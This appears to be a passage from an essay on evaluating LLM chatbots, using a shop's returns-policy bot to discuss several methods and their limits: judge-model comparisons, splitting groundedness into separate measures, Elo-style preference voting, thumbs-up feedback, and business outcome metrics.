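Comparing judge models can reveal a faulty judge when they disagree, but it is a weaker test than Regnault's because several judges can make the same error, as they did in the trip-planning experiment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of models evaluating one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgement, and may amplify shared preferences, such as for fluency over accuracy. Human readers, sales records and refund disputes are more independent checks.

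These checks may still not show how to treat a dropped condition. Regnault could ignore what people wanted thermometers for, but how the shop should judge "You can return the jacket within 30 days" depends on whether it wants to catch invented terms or prevent misunderstandings. As the shop keeps improving its measure, it may divide groundedness into several measures, much as the chemist Joseph Black distinguished temperature from the quantity of heat in the eighteenth century. The shop could count invented terms and dropped conditions separately, and improve each measure with the evidence that suits it.

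### Votes and outcomes instead of named constructs

A team could avoid naming a construct by showing people two replies and asking which they prefer. Four of the 15 participants in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues liked comparing pairs best, and one explained that what makes a summary good is too abstract to put into a detailed rubric. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect votes of this kind and turn them into ratings. In the system used for chess, the probability that people prefer a reply from A, with rating *a*, to one from B, with rating *b*, is:

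**P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a) ÷ 400))**

Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 500 points to both would change nothing. A rating therefore can't show whether either chatbot is good enough to use. As another IBM participant pointed out, when people rank a set of bad outputs, one output will still come first.

Votes also don't show what the voters were judging. A customer who hasn't read the returns policy may prefer a friendly reply that promises free shipping to a correct one that doesn't. Ratings can also hide disagreements. In the earlier example, nine colleagues preferred usefulness to tone, tone to retrieval accuracy, and retrieval accuracy to usefulness, each by 6 votes to 3. If the shop built one chatbot for each construct and the colleagues voted the same way, all three would get the same rating, even though every comparison had a clear winner.

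Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give even less detail. A participant who worked on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that the buttons don't show which of several failures occurred. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, but this reintroduces named criteria. Another participant recalled watching someone use a system that did something only roughly related to the request. The user was delighted and thought the system had done what they wanted, although the developers saw a bug.

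Outcomes can show whether a product helped. The guide by Husain and Shankar recommends tracking long-term progress with product metrics such as revenue, active users and churn (the rate at which customers leave), because a team's own checks keep changing. The shop could record how many customers contact its staff again after using the chatbot, or dispute a refund. It could also randomly assign customers to the old or new version, so that a badly made batch of jackets would probably affect both groups equally.

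But a customer who gives up in frustration may look the same in these records as one who got a good answer. The shop also has to decide which outcomes count as success. A chatbot that wrongly told people they could not return their jackets would reduce returns and might raise this month's revenue. The managers could reject that result only if they had already decided they wanted customers to get the refunds they were owed.
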